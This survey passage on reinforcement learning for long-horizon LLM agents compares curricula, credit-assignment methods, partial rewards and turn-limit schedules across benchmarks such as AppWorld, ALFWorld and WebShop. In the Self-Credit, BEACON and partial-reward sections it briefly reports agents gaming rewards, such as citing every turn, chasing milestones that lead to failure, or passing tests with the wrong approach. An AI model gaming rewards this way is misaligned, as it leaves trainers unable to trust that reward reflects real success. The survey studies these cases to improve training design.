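One way to save compute is to remove tasks that the agent rarely solves. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this with LOOP, an earlier AppWorld method, in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with six rollouts per task and left out the hardest of three difficulty levels because those tasks "did not help and even hurt performance." Their model scored 71.3% on the normal test tasks, which was then the best result for an open model.

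Pu and colleagues think the hard tasks seemed harmful only because LOOP's groups were too small. At a 5% success rate, a group of six attempts contains both successes and failures only 26% of the time. Some of Chen and colleagues' own data support this. With repeated sampling, their untrained model eventually solved 87 of the 90 available training tasks, so most of the hard tasks were solvable.

However, the coverage formula does not fully apply to LOOP, which rewarded the fraction of tests passed, so its rollouts could get different rewards even when they all failed. Hard tasks may have hurt LOOP because the model learned to pass easy tests with the wrong approach, or because of some other difference between LOOP and CANOPY. CANOPY's result shows that hard tasks can be worth keeping, but it doesn't explain why LOOP did better without them.

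Chen and colleagues also found that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduced their score from 71.3% to 61.9%. Averaged over three training runs, the drop was smaller, from 66.4% to 59.6%. In a group of 32 with one success, this division multiplies every advantage by about 5.7. Without it, the success's advantage is still 31 times the size of each failure's, but the group has much less influence on the update.

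### Starting near the goal

Another option, called a reverse curriculum, is to start attempts near the end of the task. A developer takes a successful trajectory, restores the environment to a point shortly before the finish, and trains the agent from there. Once the agent succeeds reliably, the developer moves the starting point back. On the 500-step task, an agent that starts 50 steps from the end succeeds 61% of the time, so a group of eight attempts is almost always mixed. Robotics researchers were using this method by 2017. It changes where an episode begins, unlike methods that gradually raise the limit on an episode's length.

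*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the reverse curriculum on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated store. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reverse curriculum alone reached 68.8% on WebShop, compared with an earlier published result of 56.8% for GRPO.

Training this way can make the agent depend on the example. Du and colleagues sampled eight short openings from each starting point and counted the different situations they led to. The average fell from 4.08 to 2.21 during the reverse stage, and by the end, all eight openings led to the same situation in 46% of groups. They therefore added a second stage in which the agent started from the beginning and explored on its own, which raised the WebShop score to 74.7%. A finer method of assigning credit raised it to 80.2%.

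The approach requires at least one successful trajectory per task and a way to restore intermediate states. Restoring those states, like resetting a task to its start, gets harder as tasks get longer. The agent also begins with a history free of its own mistakes, so it gets less practice at recovering from them. WebShop episodes lasted at most 15 turns and ALFWorld episodes at most 50, so neither benchmark tested these problems on tasks that take hours.

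### Demonstrations first

A developer can also fine-tune the model on successful trajectories before starting RL. If this raised the success rate on the 500-step task from 0.7% to 5%, the group size needed for an 80% chance of at least one success would fall from about 240 to 32.

Fine-tuning on the wrong demonstrations can make a model worse. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on AppWorld's reference solutions, its score fell from 39.2% to 6.2%. The solutions used information that an agent would first have to look up, so the model learned to recite steps instead of looking up what it needed. Fine-tuning on the model's own successes raised the score to 47.9%, and repeating this with new successes raised it to 58.3%.

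Demonstrations alone seem to be a poor substitute for RL. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 43% on ALFWorld after fine-tuning on ideal trajectories, against 91.4% for their RL method, which also rewards partial progress. But this comparison doesn't test demonstrations as preparation for RL. CANOPY didn't use demonstrations, but it started from a model that already solved more than a fifth of the tasks. For a model that solves almost none, demonstrations or a reverse curriculum may be the only practical way to get the first successes.

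### Signs that training is failing

Average reward can hide a loss of signal. An average of 0.5 might mean that most groups are mixed, or that the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The share of groups with only failures and the share with only successes are more useful measures, tracked separately for each difficulty level. In the CANOPY run, the hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups long after the easier ones had stopped.

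A model can also earn high training rewards while learning poorly. Every version of CANOPY in the table above ended with an average training reward above 0.93, although test scores ranged from 62.1% to 79.5%. The warning sign was a fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. In the run without a KL penalty, entropy collapsed after about 70 updates and finished at 0.038, compared with 0.217 for the full method.

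In their RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues called one form of this collapse the echo trap. When a phrase or line of reasoning happens to earn rewards, the model uses it more often, so its next batch of training data contains more of it. In a simple betting game, the model reasoned about its options in varied ways early in training but later repeated nearly the same text each time.

Reward variation within groups often fell before performance did. In one run on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the variation dropped sharply at update 40 and average reward collapsed at update 90. Spikes in update size usually came too late to be a useful warning, because the model rarely recovered after them. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse on FrozenLake with PPO, but helped less with GRPO. This kind of filter sets a hard task aside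 only until the agent begins to solve it, whereas LOOP removed such tasks permanently.

An agent can produce varied text without responding to its task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found models whose reasoning differed between attempts but could be swapped from one task to another. They detect this by checking whether the reasoning is more probable given its own task than given the other tasks in the batch. One version of this measure correlated with task success at +0.39, while the correlations for entropy, which measures variety, were slightly negative.

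They trace the problem partly to groups whose rewards vary little. In these groups the reward gives the model almost no direction, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still change the model, in much the same way for every task. CANOPY did worse without its very small KL penalty, so the risk probably comes from penalties that are strong relative to the reward signal.

Reward variation is also less informative when outcomes depend on luck. The advantage of choosing tasks by reward variation shrank as Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake more random, and it had disappeared by the time 80% of moves were random. Long software tasks can have the same problem when attempts turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions.

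## Working out which steps deserve the credit

Suppose an agent spends 200 turns on the date bug. At turn 6 it misreads the user's complaint and decides that the fault is in the code that parses dates, when it is in a table of time zones. The other 199 turns are competent. The agent reads the parser carefully, writes sensible tests, fixes a small error it finds there and submits a clean patch to the wrong file. The hidden tests fail. If half of the rollouts in the group succeeded, GRPO gives every turn of this one an advantage of −1, so the update discourages the careful reading and the sensible tests as strongly as the misreading.

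Over many rollouts, the credit that careful reading receives in successes slowly cancels these undeserved penalties. Suppose each of the other 199 turns pushes some weight in the model up or down by one unit at random, and the misreading always pushes it down by one. The random pushes typically add up to about √199, or 14 units, so the trainer must average about 200 rollouts before the noise is as small as the signal. On a 20-turn task with one decisive turn, about 20 rollouts are enough.

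Credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit for an outcome among the actions that led to it. While developing BEACON, a milestone-based method, Wang and colleagues measured how often GRPO gave the same action in the same state advantages of opposite signs in different rollouts. On ALFWorld, this happened at worst to over 40% of the actions that agents repeated in identical states, and less than 20% of the gradient remained after the opposing signals cancelled. Some contradiction is unavoidable, since a good action doesn't guarantee success.

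### Does the noise grow exponentially?

Researchers disagree about how fast the noise grows with the horizon. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *From Outcomes to Actions* that variance can grow exponentially. The reward that follows a good action depends on every later action, any of which can ruin the rollout, so the same action earns different rewards in different rollouts. Zhang argues that the horizon alone does not determine gradient variance, which also depends on the baseline, on how the gradients of different actions vary together, and on which trajectories the policy produces. Elsewhere in the same survey, Zhang is less cautious, writing that variance is proportional to the number of turns and that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times lower at 100 turns than at a single turn.

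The exponential claim can be right about noise relative to signal, if the success rate falls exponentially with length. It cannot be about the variance of a pass-fail reward, which never exceeds 0.25 however many turns the rollout has. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) consider a task with n required steps that each succeed independently with probability p. They prove that with an outcome reward, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p^(n/2). In their proof, the variance itself shrinks on very long tasks because almost every rollout earns zero, but the average update shrinks faster. The same exponential decline increased the group sizes needed for a 500-step task.

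The linear estimate assumes that the success rate stays the same as tasks lengthen and that every turn adds a similar amount of unrelated noise. Neither is exactly true of real rollouts. If an agent spends 150 of its 200 turns on actions it was almost certain to take, such as rerunning tests after an edit, those turns add little noise, because the gradient of a near-certain action is usually close to zero. But if many turns push the weights in the same direction, the variance can grow with the square of their number. Zhang's more cautious statement therefore seems right, and the success rate and the number of uncertain decisions are more informative to a trainer than the turn count.

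The formal results in Jiang and colleagues' argument concern the baseline, the expected reward that the trainer subtracts. GRPO uses the group's average reward at every turn, which estimates the chance of success from the start of the task. They give the extra variance from using a baseline b instead of the best one, b*:

extra variance = E[‖∇ log π‖²] · (b − b*)²

After the misreading, the agent's chance of success might be 2% instead of 50%, yet GRPO still measures the failure against a 50% baseline for another 194 turns. In a search experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the fixed baseline and the real chance of success could grow as they allowed more turns. Their remedy uses a text-embedding model to pool actions with similar meanings, so that evidence about one search query also counts for a reworded version.

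### Value models and matching states

A value model can supply a baseline that changes during the rollout. The change in its prediction of the eventual reward measures what a turn contributed:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the prediction before turn t, and rₜ is any reward for the turn itself, which is zero until the end. If the misreading lowers the prediction from 0.50 to 0.02, turn 6 gets −0.48 and the 194 turns after it share the remaining −0.02. PPO usually blends in the changes at later turns, with weights that shrink by a factor λ (leaving out the discount on later rewards):

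Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the advantage depends entirely on the value model. With λ = 1, it is the final reward minus V(sₜ), which relies less on the value model but brings back the noise from later turns. The five turns before the misreading then each get an advantage of −0.50, even though they did not cause the failure.

Using a value model requires training a second model, often as large as the agent, to judge very long trajectories from one number each. If the value model doesn't recognize that the parser is the wrong place, it will keep predicting 0.50 until the tests fail, then assign the blame to the last turn. Jiang and colleagues report that PPO stays stable in longer interactions where GRPO's reward can suddenly collapse, but learns more slowly while the value model warms up. A value model also works with a single rollout per task, since the baseline no longer comes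 from a group.

Trainers can make the prediction easier by giving the value model information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer, as in the SWEET-RL method Zhang describes. A value model given the correct patch could detect the misreading at once. Trainers can also replace prediction with measurement by restoring the environment to its state after each turn and running several continuations from there. With four continuations per turn, averaging 100 turns each, a 200-turn rollout requires 80,000 extra turns, equivalent to 400 full rollouts.

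GiGPO, which Lang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets local comparisons from rollouts that the trainer already has. It collects the turns in a group at which agents faced exactly the same observation and compares what followed:

step advantage = (return after this turn − mean return for the matched turns) / standard deviation

GiGPO compares the actions that agents take after the same observation, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage with a fixed weight. For example, when three agents face the same failing test, one might open the time zone table while the other two open the parser. GiGPO credits the first choice if that agent succeeds and the others fail. This comparison adds almost no computation, but it needs observations to recur. Two long software repairs soon differ in their files, edits and logs, so few of their observations match. Agents with identical observations can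 also have different histories, which the comparison ignores.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which varies the balance between the two advantages from turn to turn. It gives the step advantage more weight when the agent's response was improbable compared with its other responses in the same rollout. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed balance and 88.5% when the weights were shuffled among the turns. The calculation took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second training iteration.

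### Judging turns in hindsight

Once a rollout has ended, the trainer can use the ending to reassess each action. HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, developed, scores an action by how much more probable it becomes once the model knows that the attempt succeeded:

ρₜ = P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ)

hindsight value = ρₜ × discounted final reward

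HCAPO adds the successful ending to the prompt and has the agent's model compute the probability of each recorded action. It divides each score by the average for actions in the same rollout, because the original denominator is hard to estimate. It then normalizes the hindsight values and adds them to GRPO's advantage. Scoring takes about 8.3% of training time because the model only processes existing text. WebShop attempts also took fewer steps, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

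However, the formula cannot identify the misreading, because a failed rollout has a final reward of zero and so every turn in it has a hindsight value of zero. HCAPO can separate useful turns from wasted ones only in successful rollouts.

Hindsight also cannot establish that an action caused the success. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and outcomes may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its rollouts, following a cue that the record omits, and always succeeds. Every restart may have prevented a failure, or the restarts may have made no difference and restarting in the other half would have caused failures. To find out, the trainer has to restore the same state and try both actions, which again requires running extra continuations.

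Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the agent name its own decisive turns. Each summary that the agent writes during compaction must cite the turns that contained critical evidence. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the trainer checks the citations against the rest of the group. It matches similar turns, such as searches that found many of the same documents, and multiplies each turn's advantage by a weight:

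| Turn | Weight |
|---|---|
| In a success; at least two successes and no failures cite a match | Large boost |
| In a success; both successes and failures cite a match | 1 |
| Any other cited turn in a success | Ordinary boost |
| In a failure; at least two failures and no successes cite a match | Extra penalty |
| Any other turn | 1 |

If the same misreading is cited in a second failed rollout, turn 6 gets a heavier penalty. But the other 199 turns keep their full negative advantage, because no weight is below 1.

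On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions about a fixed collection of documents, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with Self-Credit answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 33.3% with GRPO. A method that used summaries without turn-level credit reached 36.9%, so better context management explains only part of the gain. The lead over the best competing method was 5.6 points, or fewer than five of the 83 test questions, although the scores are averages over three runs. The group comparison was essential, since the score fell to 34.9% without the extra penalty for repeated failures. The score was 38.6% with random citations.

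### Rewarding progress before the end

Process rewards score each step as it happens, usually with a model as judge. Zhang points out that they suit mathematics better than agentic work. A judge can check a line of algebra, but whether a search query was good depends on what it returns. Adding up the scores can also obscure a fatal error. If 199 correct steps earn 1 each and the misreading earns 0, the total is 199 out of 200. PURE, a method in Zhang's survey, instead values a position by its lowest-scoring future step, so correct steps can't make up for a fatal error.

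Judging every turn takes a lot of compute. If a rollout has 200 turns of 2,000 tokens each, the judge reads an average of 200,000 tokens of history per call, or 40 million in total, unless it can reuse its earlier processing.

BEACON avoids the judge by rewarding milestones that the environment can report, such as picking up an object in ALFWorld or reaching a product page in WebShop. If a segment of the rollout ends with a milestone at turn tₖ, each turn t in the segment earns

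rₜ = R × 0.95^(tₖ − t)

where R is the reward for a milestone. Turns after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON compares these rewards only among rollouts that reached the same milestone, then adds the result to GRPO's advantage. A rollout that fails late therefore still provides some positive credit for its early progress.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld tasks whose shortest solution takes more than seven steps rose from 53.5% with GRPO to 92.9% with the milestone method. On tasks of up to four steps, it rose from 76.7% to 96.8%. The milestones have to be meaningful. Five randomly placed ones gave 74.2% success across all tasks, barely above GRPO's 72.8%, while the method still reached 82.8% with half of the real milestones removed.

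For hours-long tasks, someone has to define milestones and place them close together, because distant actions get little credit. If credit decays by a factor of 0.95 per turn, an action 100 turns before a milestone earns only 0.6% of the reward. Milestones can also be misleading, since an agent repairing the wrong file can still write a test and make it pass.

### Progressive point matching

Progressive point matching, which Fu and colleagues published in September 2026, rewards progress along a known solution. A language model breaks a reference solution into short statements called reasoning points, ending with the final answer. One synthetic word problem asks for the number of public high schools in a fictional district, and its solution has nine points. Four of them are that the district has 8 private middle schools, that its total is therefore x + 8, that the total is 11, and that x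 = 3.

A judge model then reads the agent's attempt up to the end of each segment. Let φ(s) be the number of reference points that the agent has reached in state s. The reward for a segment is the number of points it adds:

r = φ(state after) − φ(state before)

If the first quarter of an attempt establishes three points, the second none, the third four and the last none, the rewards are 3, 0, 4 and 0. In the total, the intermediate values cancel:

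(φ₁ − φ₀) + (φ₂ − φ₁) + … + (φ_T − φ_T₋₁) = φ_T − φ₀ = φ_T

The total therefore depends only on which points the agent reached, and the agent can't earn more by repeating itself. This cancellation doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. An attempt that reaches eight of the nine reference points and then gives a wrong answer would earn 8, while a correct solution by another route might reach only four and earn 4.

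Fu and colleagues solve this with a graph that shows which points depend on which. Reaching a later point counts as reaching the points that lead to it, and reaching the answer counts as reaching all n. Only a correct answer then earns the maximum reward. If some policy always reaches the answer, this reward and the outcome reward have the same optimal policies.

Their theorem compares signal-to-noise ratios, meaning the average of the gradient estimate divided by its standard deviation. It assumes that the agent attempts one point per turn and reaches each with the same probability p once its prerequisites are in place. The table shows how the ratio changes from its value at n = 8 when p is 0.9, ignoring constants:

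| Reward | Growth | n = 8 | n = 24 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | p^(n/2) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.00004 |
| Points, with one total for the whole rollout | 1/√n | 1 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Points by turn, each depending on the one before | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Points by turn, all independent | √n | 1 | 1.7 | 5 |

The number of rollouts needed grows with the inverse square of the ratio. Going from 8 points to 200 multiplies the number of rollouts by 25 if the trainer credits every turn with the total, and by about 600 million if it uses the outcome reward. The total is rarely zero, but it still makes each turn's credit depend on luck in all the other turns. Scoring each turn separately removes most of that noise. For other dependency graphs, the ratio under by-turn scoring falls no faster than 1/log n under certain conditions, and no faster than 1/√n in the worst case.

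The ratio is constant for a chain of dependent points, but nearly all of the signal concerns the beginning of the chain. At p = 0.9, an agent gets through about nine points before failing, however long the chain is. The by-turn estimate also gives a turn no credit for the later points it makes possible. An agent that spends ten turns writing a script to reproduce the bug might earn nothing for it, even if every later step relies on the script.

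Fu and colleagues tested the method on number puzzles, matrix operations and GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems with a chosen number of operations, n. On GSM-Infinite they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 million tokens, dividing attempts of up to 4,096 tokens into four segments. These are the success rates:

| Method | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
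| Outcome reward | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Process reward | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Point matching, one total per rollout | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Point matching by segment | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

On the easiest problems, scoring by segment was slightly worse than the outcome reward. It was about five times as successful at n = 16 and about twice as successful at n = 24, though the model still failed four times out of five. These runs added the outcome reward to the segment points. Without it, the score at n = 24 fell to 0.063, close to that of the untrained model.

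The method also helped on 382 competition problems that an untrained model had never solved in 16 attempts. Training on points alone, with 4,096 tokens per attempt, raised the success rate at 16,384 tokens from 0.4% to 3.5%, while outcome rewards left it at 0.4%. The advantage was smaller on a more ordinary set of mathematics problems, where successes were more common, with the method scoring 45.9% and GRPO 44.1%.

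The method would be harder to apply to long agentic tasks. It needs a reference solution, and a software task made from a pull request comes with the final patch but not the steps that led to it. It also assumes that an agent never loses progress. That is reasonable in mathematics, where proving one lemma doesn't undo another, but an agent editing code can break a feature it finished earlier. Fu and colleagues leave agentic coding to future work.

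### Do partial rewards create a proxy?

The usual objection to partial rewards is that the agent learns to collect them instead of finishing the task. Fu and colleagues' guarantee rules this out only for perfect policies. Suppose one policy solves the nine-point problem half the time and otherwise reaches no points, while another always reaches eight points and never solves it. The first averages 4.5 and the second 8, so the reward favors the policy that always fails. Classical reward shaping avoids this by taking back the partial credit when an attempt fails, whereas progressive point matching lets the agent keep it by design.

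Experiments support the objection when partial rewards are used alone. Without the advantage for the final outcome, BEACON's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, because the agent learned to reach milestones in ways that later led to failure. On WebShop, where milestones lead more directly to the purchase, it fell only from 75.6% to 67.9% and remained above GRPO's 56.8%. Adding the outcome reward doesn't always solve the problem. On GSM-Infinite, training with the process reward, which included the outcome reward, scored less than half as much as training with the outcome reward alone at n = 8.

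But on the competition problems, where the model learned nothing from outcome rewards, points alone increased real success. Partial rewards are therefore most useful for tasks that the agent almost never completes. They are harder to justify once groups contain both successes and failures, since CANOPY reached its AppWorld results with the outcome reward alone. The objection applies less to value models and state matching because they redistribute the outcome reward instead of adding another, though a bad prediction can still credit the wrong steps.

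### What ALFWorld and WebShop can show

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from two benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value model | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
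| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| BEACON | 91.4 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 79.7 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

These results are good evidence that a single shared advantage wastes information, even in short episodes, but weak evidence about which method is best. Tan and colleagues copied their baselines from earlier papers, as did the GACA paper, which reports the best checkpoint from up to 300 training updates for the smaller ALFWorld model. A version with only episode-level credit, trained and reported the same way, reached 85.9%, far above the 72.8% quoted for GRPO. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point lead over GRPO therefore comes from something other than finer credit, perhaps longer training.

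The ranking also changed with model size. PPO was well behind GRPO with the smaller model and slightly ahead with the larger one, so the table is weak evidence about how well value models would work for agents with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The benchmarks also suit some of the methods unusually well. Observations often recur in a small simulated house, which GiGPO requires, and both simulators report events that can serve as milestones. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, Yin and colleagues found that a model trained with GiGPO scored 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for one trained with GRPO and 23.4% for the untrained model.

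According to Zhang, typical episodes last 5 to 20 turns on ALFWorld and WebShop, and 20 to more than 100 on SWE-bench. Even the BrowseComp-Plus attempts in Self-Credit average just under 40 turns, about a fifth the length of the 200-turn repair.

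## Training on pieces shorter than the whole task

Besides assigning credit more finely, developers can shorten the episodes themselves, so that each reward covers fewer decisions. Full-length training exposes the agent to the conditions it will meet in use, including the consequences of its own early mistakes, but successes are rare and an attempt may take hours. Shorter episodes give more frequent rewards for less compute, but the developer has to assume that what the agent learns in 20 turns will still work at turn 200.

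Training on shorter pieces is safest when a good next move depends little on how much of the task remains. For example, reading a failing test and finding the file it points to is much the same job at turn 10 and at turn 150. Training this way is riskier when early decisions restrict later ones. A program's design may suit its first feature but make the tenth nearly impossible to add, and an agent trained only on building first features never learns to avoid such designs.

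### Lengthening a task without changing its rules

Long tasks usually involve harder reasoning too, so poor results on them don't show that length is the cause. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by building tasks that have identical rules, require the same kind of reasoning, and differ only in how many actions a solution takes.

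In their Sudoku tasks, the number of empty cells in the 9 × 9 grid sets the task's length. A puzzle with 45 empty cells needs more than twice as many correct entries as one with 20, but the logic behind each entry is the same. According to labindex's entry on the study, *horizon length*, the researchers mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter model and on closed models such as GPT-5-mini.

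In Kim and colleagues' study, increasing task length alone made RL training collapse. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that training was stable at the two shortest levels but failed at the next two, where puzzles had about 20 to 30 empty cells. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the familiar problems of rare successes and credit assignment.

One remedy was the macro action, which combines several basic actions in one turn. Filling 45 cells three at a time takes 15 turns instead of 45. If the agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each turn, regardless of how many cells it fills, its chance of filling every cell correctly rises from 40% to 74%. If the 2% applies to each cell instead, the chance stays at 40%, but each reward still covers fewer turns. WisPaper reports that letting the model choose how many cells to fill worked better than fixing the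 number, which can force it to guess at a cell it can't yet work out.

The other remedy was to reward subgoals, such as completing one 3 × 3 block, so that a mistake in the last block no longer cancels the credit for the first. Sudoku suits this unusually well because a program can check each block and a correct block stays correct. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that the two remedies made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, on a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, and on web navigation.

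Models trained this way could also solve longer tasks than any they had trained on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. Higher accuracy per step can explain this, since an agent that fills 98.5% of cells correctly completes 69% of puzzles with 25 empty cells and 51% of those with 45. Conversely, labindex reports that training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the episodes again.

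This is strong evidence that length by itself can make RL fail, but weaker evidence that short training is enough for hours of office or software work. The increase from 30 cells to 45 is only a factor of 1.5. A Sudoku grid also shows the agent everything it needs, so it doesn't have to remember what it learned 40 turns ago. And WisPaper notes that the training didn't help with puzzles that required unfamiliar techniques.

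Related support comes from offline RL, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of new attempts. papernotes' *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* summarizes experiments with up to a billion recorded steps, in which long horizons were the main obstacle to getting better results from more data. One remedy was to add up the rewards over n recorded steps before relying on a value model's prediction. With n = 50, information about a reward 1,000 steps away passes through 20 predictions instead of 1,000, so errors have fewer chances to build up. This benefit doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which uses no such chain of predictions.

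### Raising the turn limit during training

A developer can also keep the whole task but allow fewer turns per attempt early in training. A weak agent that has gone wrong by turn 20 rarely recovers by turn 75, and the extra 55 turns use compute and add noise to training.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer research questions about images by searching the web. They limited each rollout to 25 turns for the first five updates, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. Each update used 512 rollouts, which took an average of 14.8 minutes to collect during the first five updates and 25.3 minutes after that.

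The attempts lengthened much less than the turn limit did. Agents made 14.3 tool calls on average in the first five updates and 21.7 in the last five, so the 75-turn limit affected only a minority of rollouts. Failed attempts used more calls than successful ones throughout, which fits the idea that weak agents waste long budgets. But some questions did need the higher limit. The final agent scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of visual web research, with a 75-turn limit and 35.7% with a 50-turn limit.

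It is unclear whether the gradual increase helped. When Tai and colleagues allowed 75 turns from the start, the agent at first did about as well as one limited to 25 turns, then got worse. But that run also used a larger teacher model throughout to score the agent's tokens, while the main run dropped the teacher after five updates. A 25-turn run that kept the teacher for ten updates also got worse, so the teacher may have caused the decline rather than the turn limit.

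A fixed schedule also requires someone to guess in advance how long attempts should become. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, set the limit from the lengths of the agent's own successes:

new limit = 0.9 × old limit + 0.1 × (P90 + 10)

P90 is the number of turns within which 90% of the last 100 successful rollouts finished. If the limit is 15 turns and P90 is 14, the target is 24 and the formula raises the limit to 15.9. If the limit is 50 and P90 is 22, the target is 32 and the formula lowers the limit to 48.2.

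They first trained separate 7-billion-parameter models with fixed limits. On AppWorld, the score for the best of eight attempts rose from about 17% with a 10-turn limit to about 60% with 30 turns, then leveled off. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn function calls, it leveled off at about 20 turns. They then compared ways of setting the limit. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
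|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Raised in stages to 50 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| Raised steadily to 50 | 36.2 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

Elastic Horizon did best in every column, and at the most token-intensive point of training on AppWorld it used 25% fewer tokens per update than a fixed 50-turn limit. The reason for its higher scores is less certain. Results on AppWorld had already leveled off by 50 turns, so an excessive limit doesn't explain the 12-point gap with the larger model. Gradually increasing the limit isn't essential for a high score, since CANOPY reached 79.5% on AppWorld with a fixed 50-turn limit, though it used a newer model and 32 rollouts per task.

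The method can also keep the limit too low for the longest tasks. A task that needs 60 turns can't succeed under a 30-turn limit, so it never adds a long success to the record. If the other tasks finish within 20 turns, the limit settles at 30 and the long task remains impossible to complete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one limit for all tasks can leave the hard ones with too few turns.

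### Chaining short problems into long ones

When long training tasks are scarce, developers can build them from short ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) linked grade-school math problems so that each answer became a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is right.

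They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 updates on single problems, then for 200 on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table compares its accuracy before training, after training only on shorter chains, and after training that included longer ones:

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on shorter chains only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
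| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems did little for chains of two, but training on chains of up to four gave almost all of the gain on chains of five. Going from one problem to two seems to require a separate skill, carrying a result forward, which then also helps with longer chains. The untrained model's scores support this. It solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains if errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Accuracy per step therefore doesn't fully determine how well a model does on longer chains.

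The order of training also mattered. Training only on five-problem chains didn't improve performance on long chains, and neither did training on a random mixture of lengths with the same compute. Each stage makes the next one learnable by raising the share of groups of eight attempts that contain both a success and a failure. That share is 25% at a 3.6% success rate and 54% at 9.2%, the rate after training on chains of up to four problems.

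*R-Horizon* (2025) describes another way to chain problems together for RL. Both methods were tested on reasoning without an environment. A chain of arithmetic problems is a simple kind of long task because its parts are already separated, whereas an agent working on a long software project has to identify the parts itself.

### When an episode outgrows the context

Sometimes a developer has to divide an episode because the model can't read all of it at once. At 2,000 tokens per turn, a 200-turn repair produces 400,000 tokens, but an agent with a 128,000-token context fills it around turn 64. If the harness stops the agent there, the rollout gets no reward, however good the work was.

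Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, halved the token budget of a 9-billion-parameter web search agent from 128,000 to 64,000. The share of attempts that produced a valid answer fell from 99.88% to 66.97%, and accuracy on XBench, a set of search questions, fell from 59.8% to 22.8%. In training with the smaller budget, many rollouts hit the limit. The agent then began to search and write less, and its reward fell to nearly zero. Presumably the updates discouraged thorough searches because those were the ones that ran out of tokens.

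A larger budget alone was not enough. Search results pile up in the context, and most soon stop being useful, so Nong and colleagues kept all of the agent's reasoning and tool calls but only the five most recent tool outputs, replacing older ones with a short marker. Without this limit, reward barely rose during training and XBench accuracy was 49.6%. The agent trained with the limit made more tool calls per question (54.9 compared with 29.5), but its context at the end of an attempt averaged 19,303 tokens instead of 51,255.

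For much longer tasks, *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cuts trajectories into overlapping pieces. It trains a 106-billion-parameter agent for PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine learning papers without the original code and a judge model scores the results against a rubric. An attempt can take more than 12 hours. Every piece begins with the task and the part of the trajectory where the agent reads the paper it has to reproduce, followed by as many later turns as fit in the context. The overlap preserves some continuity between pieces.

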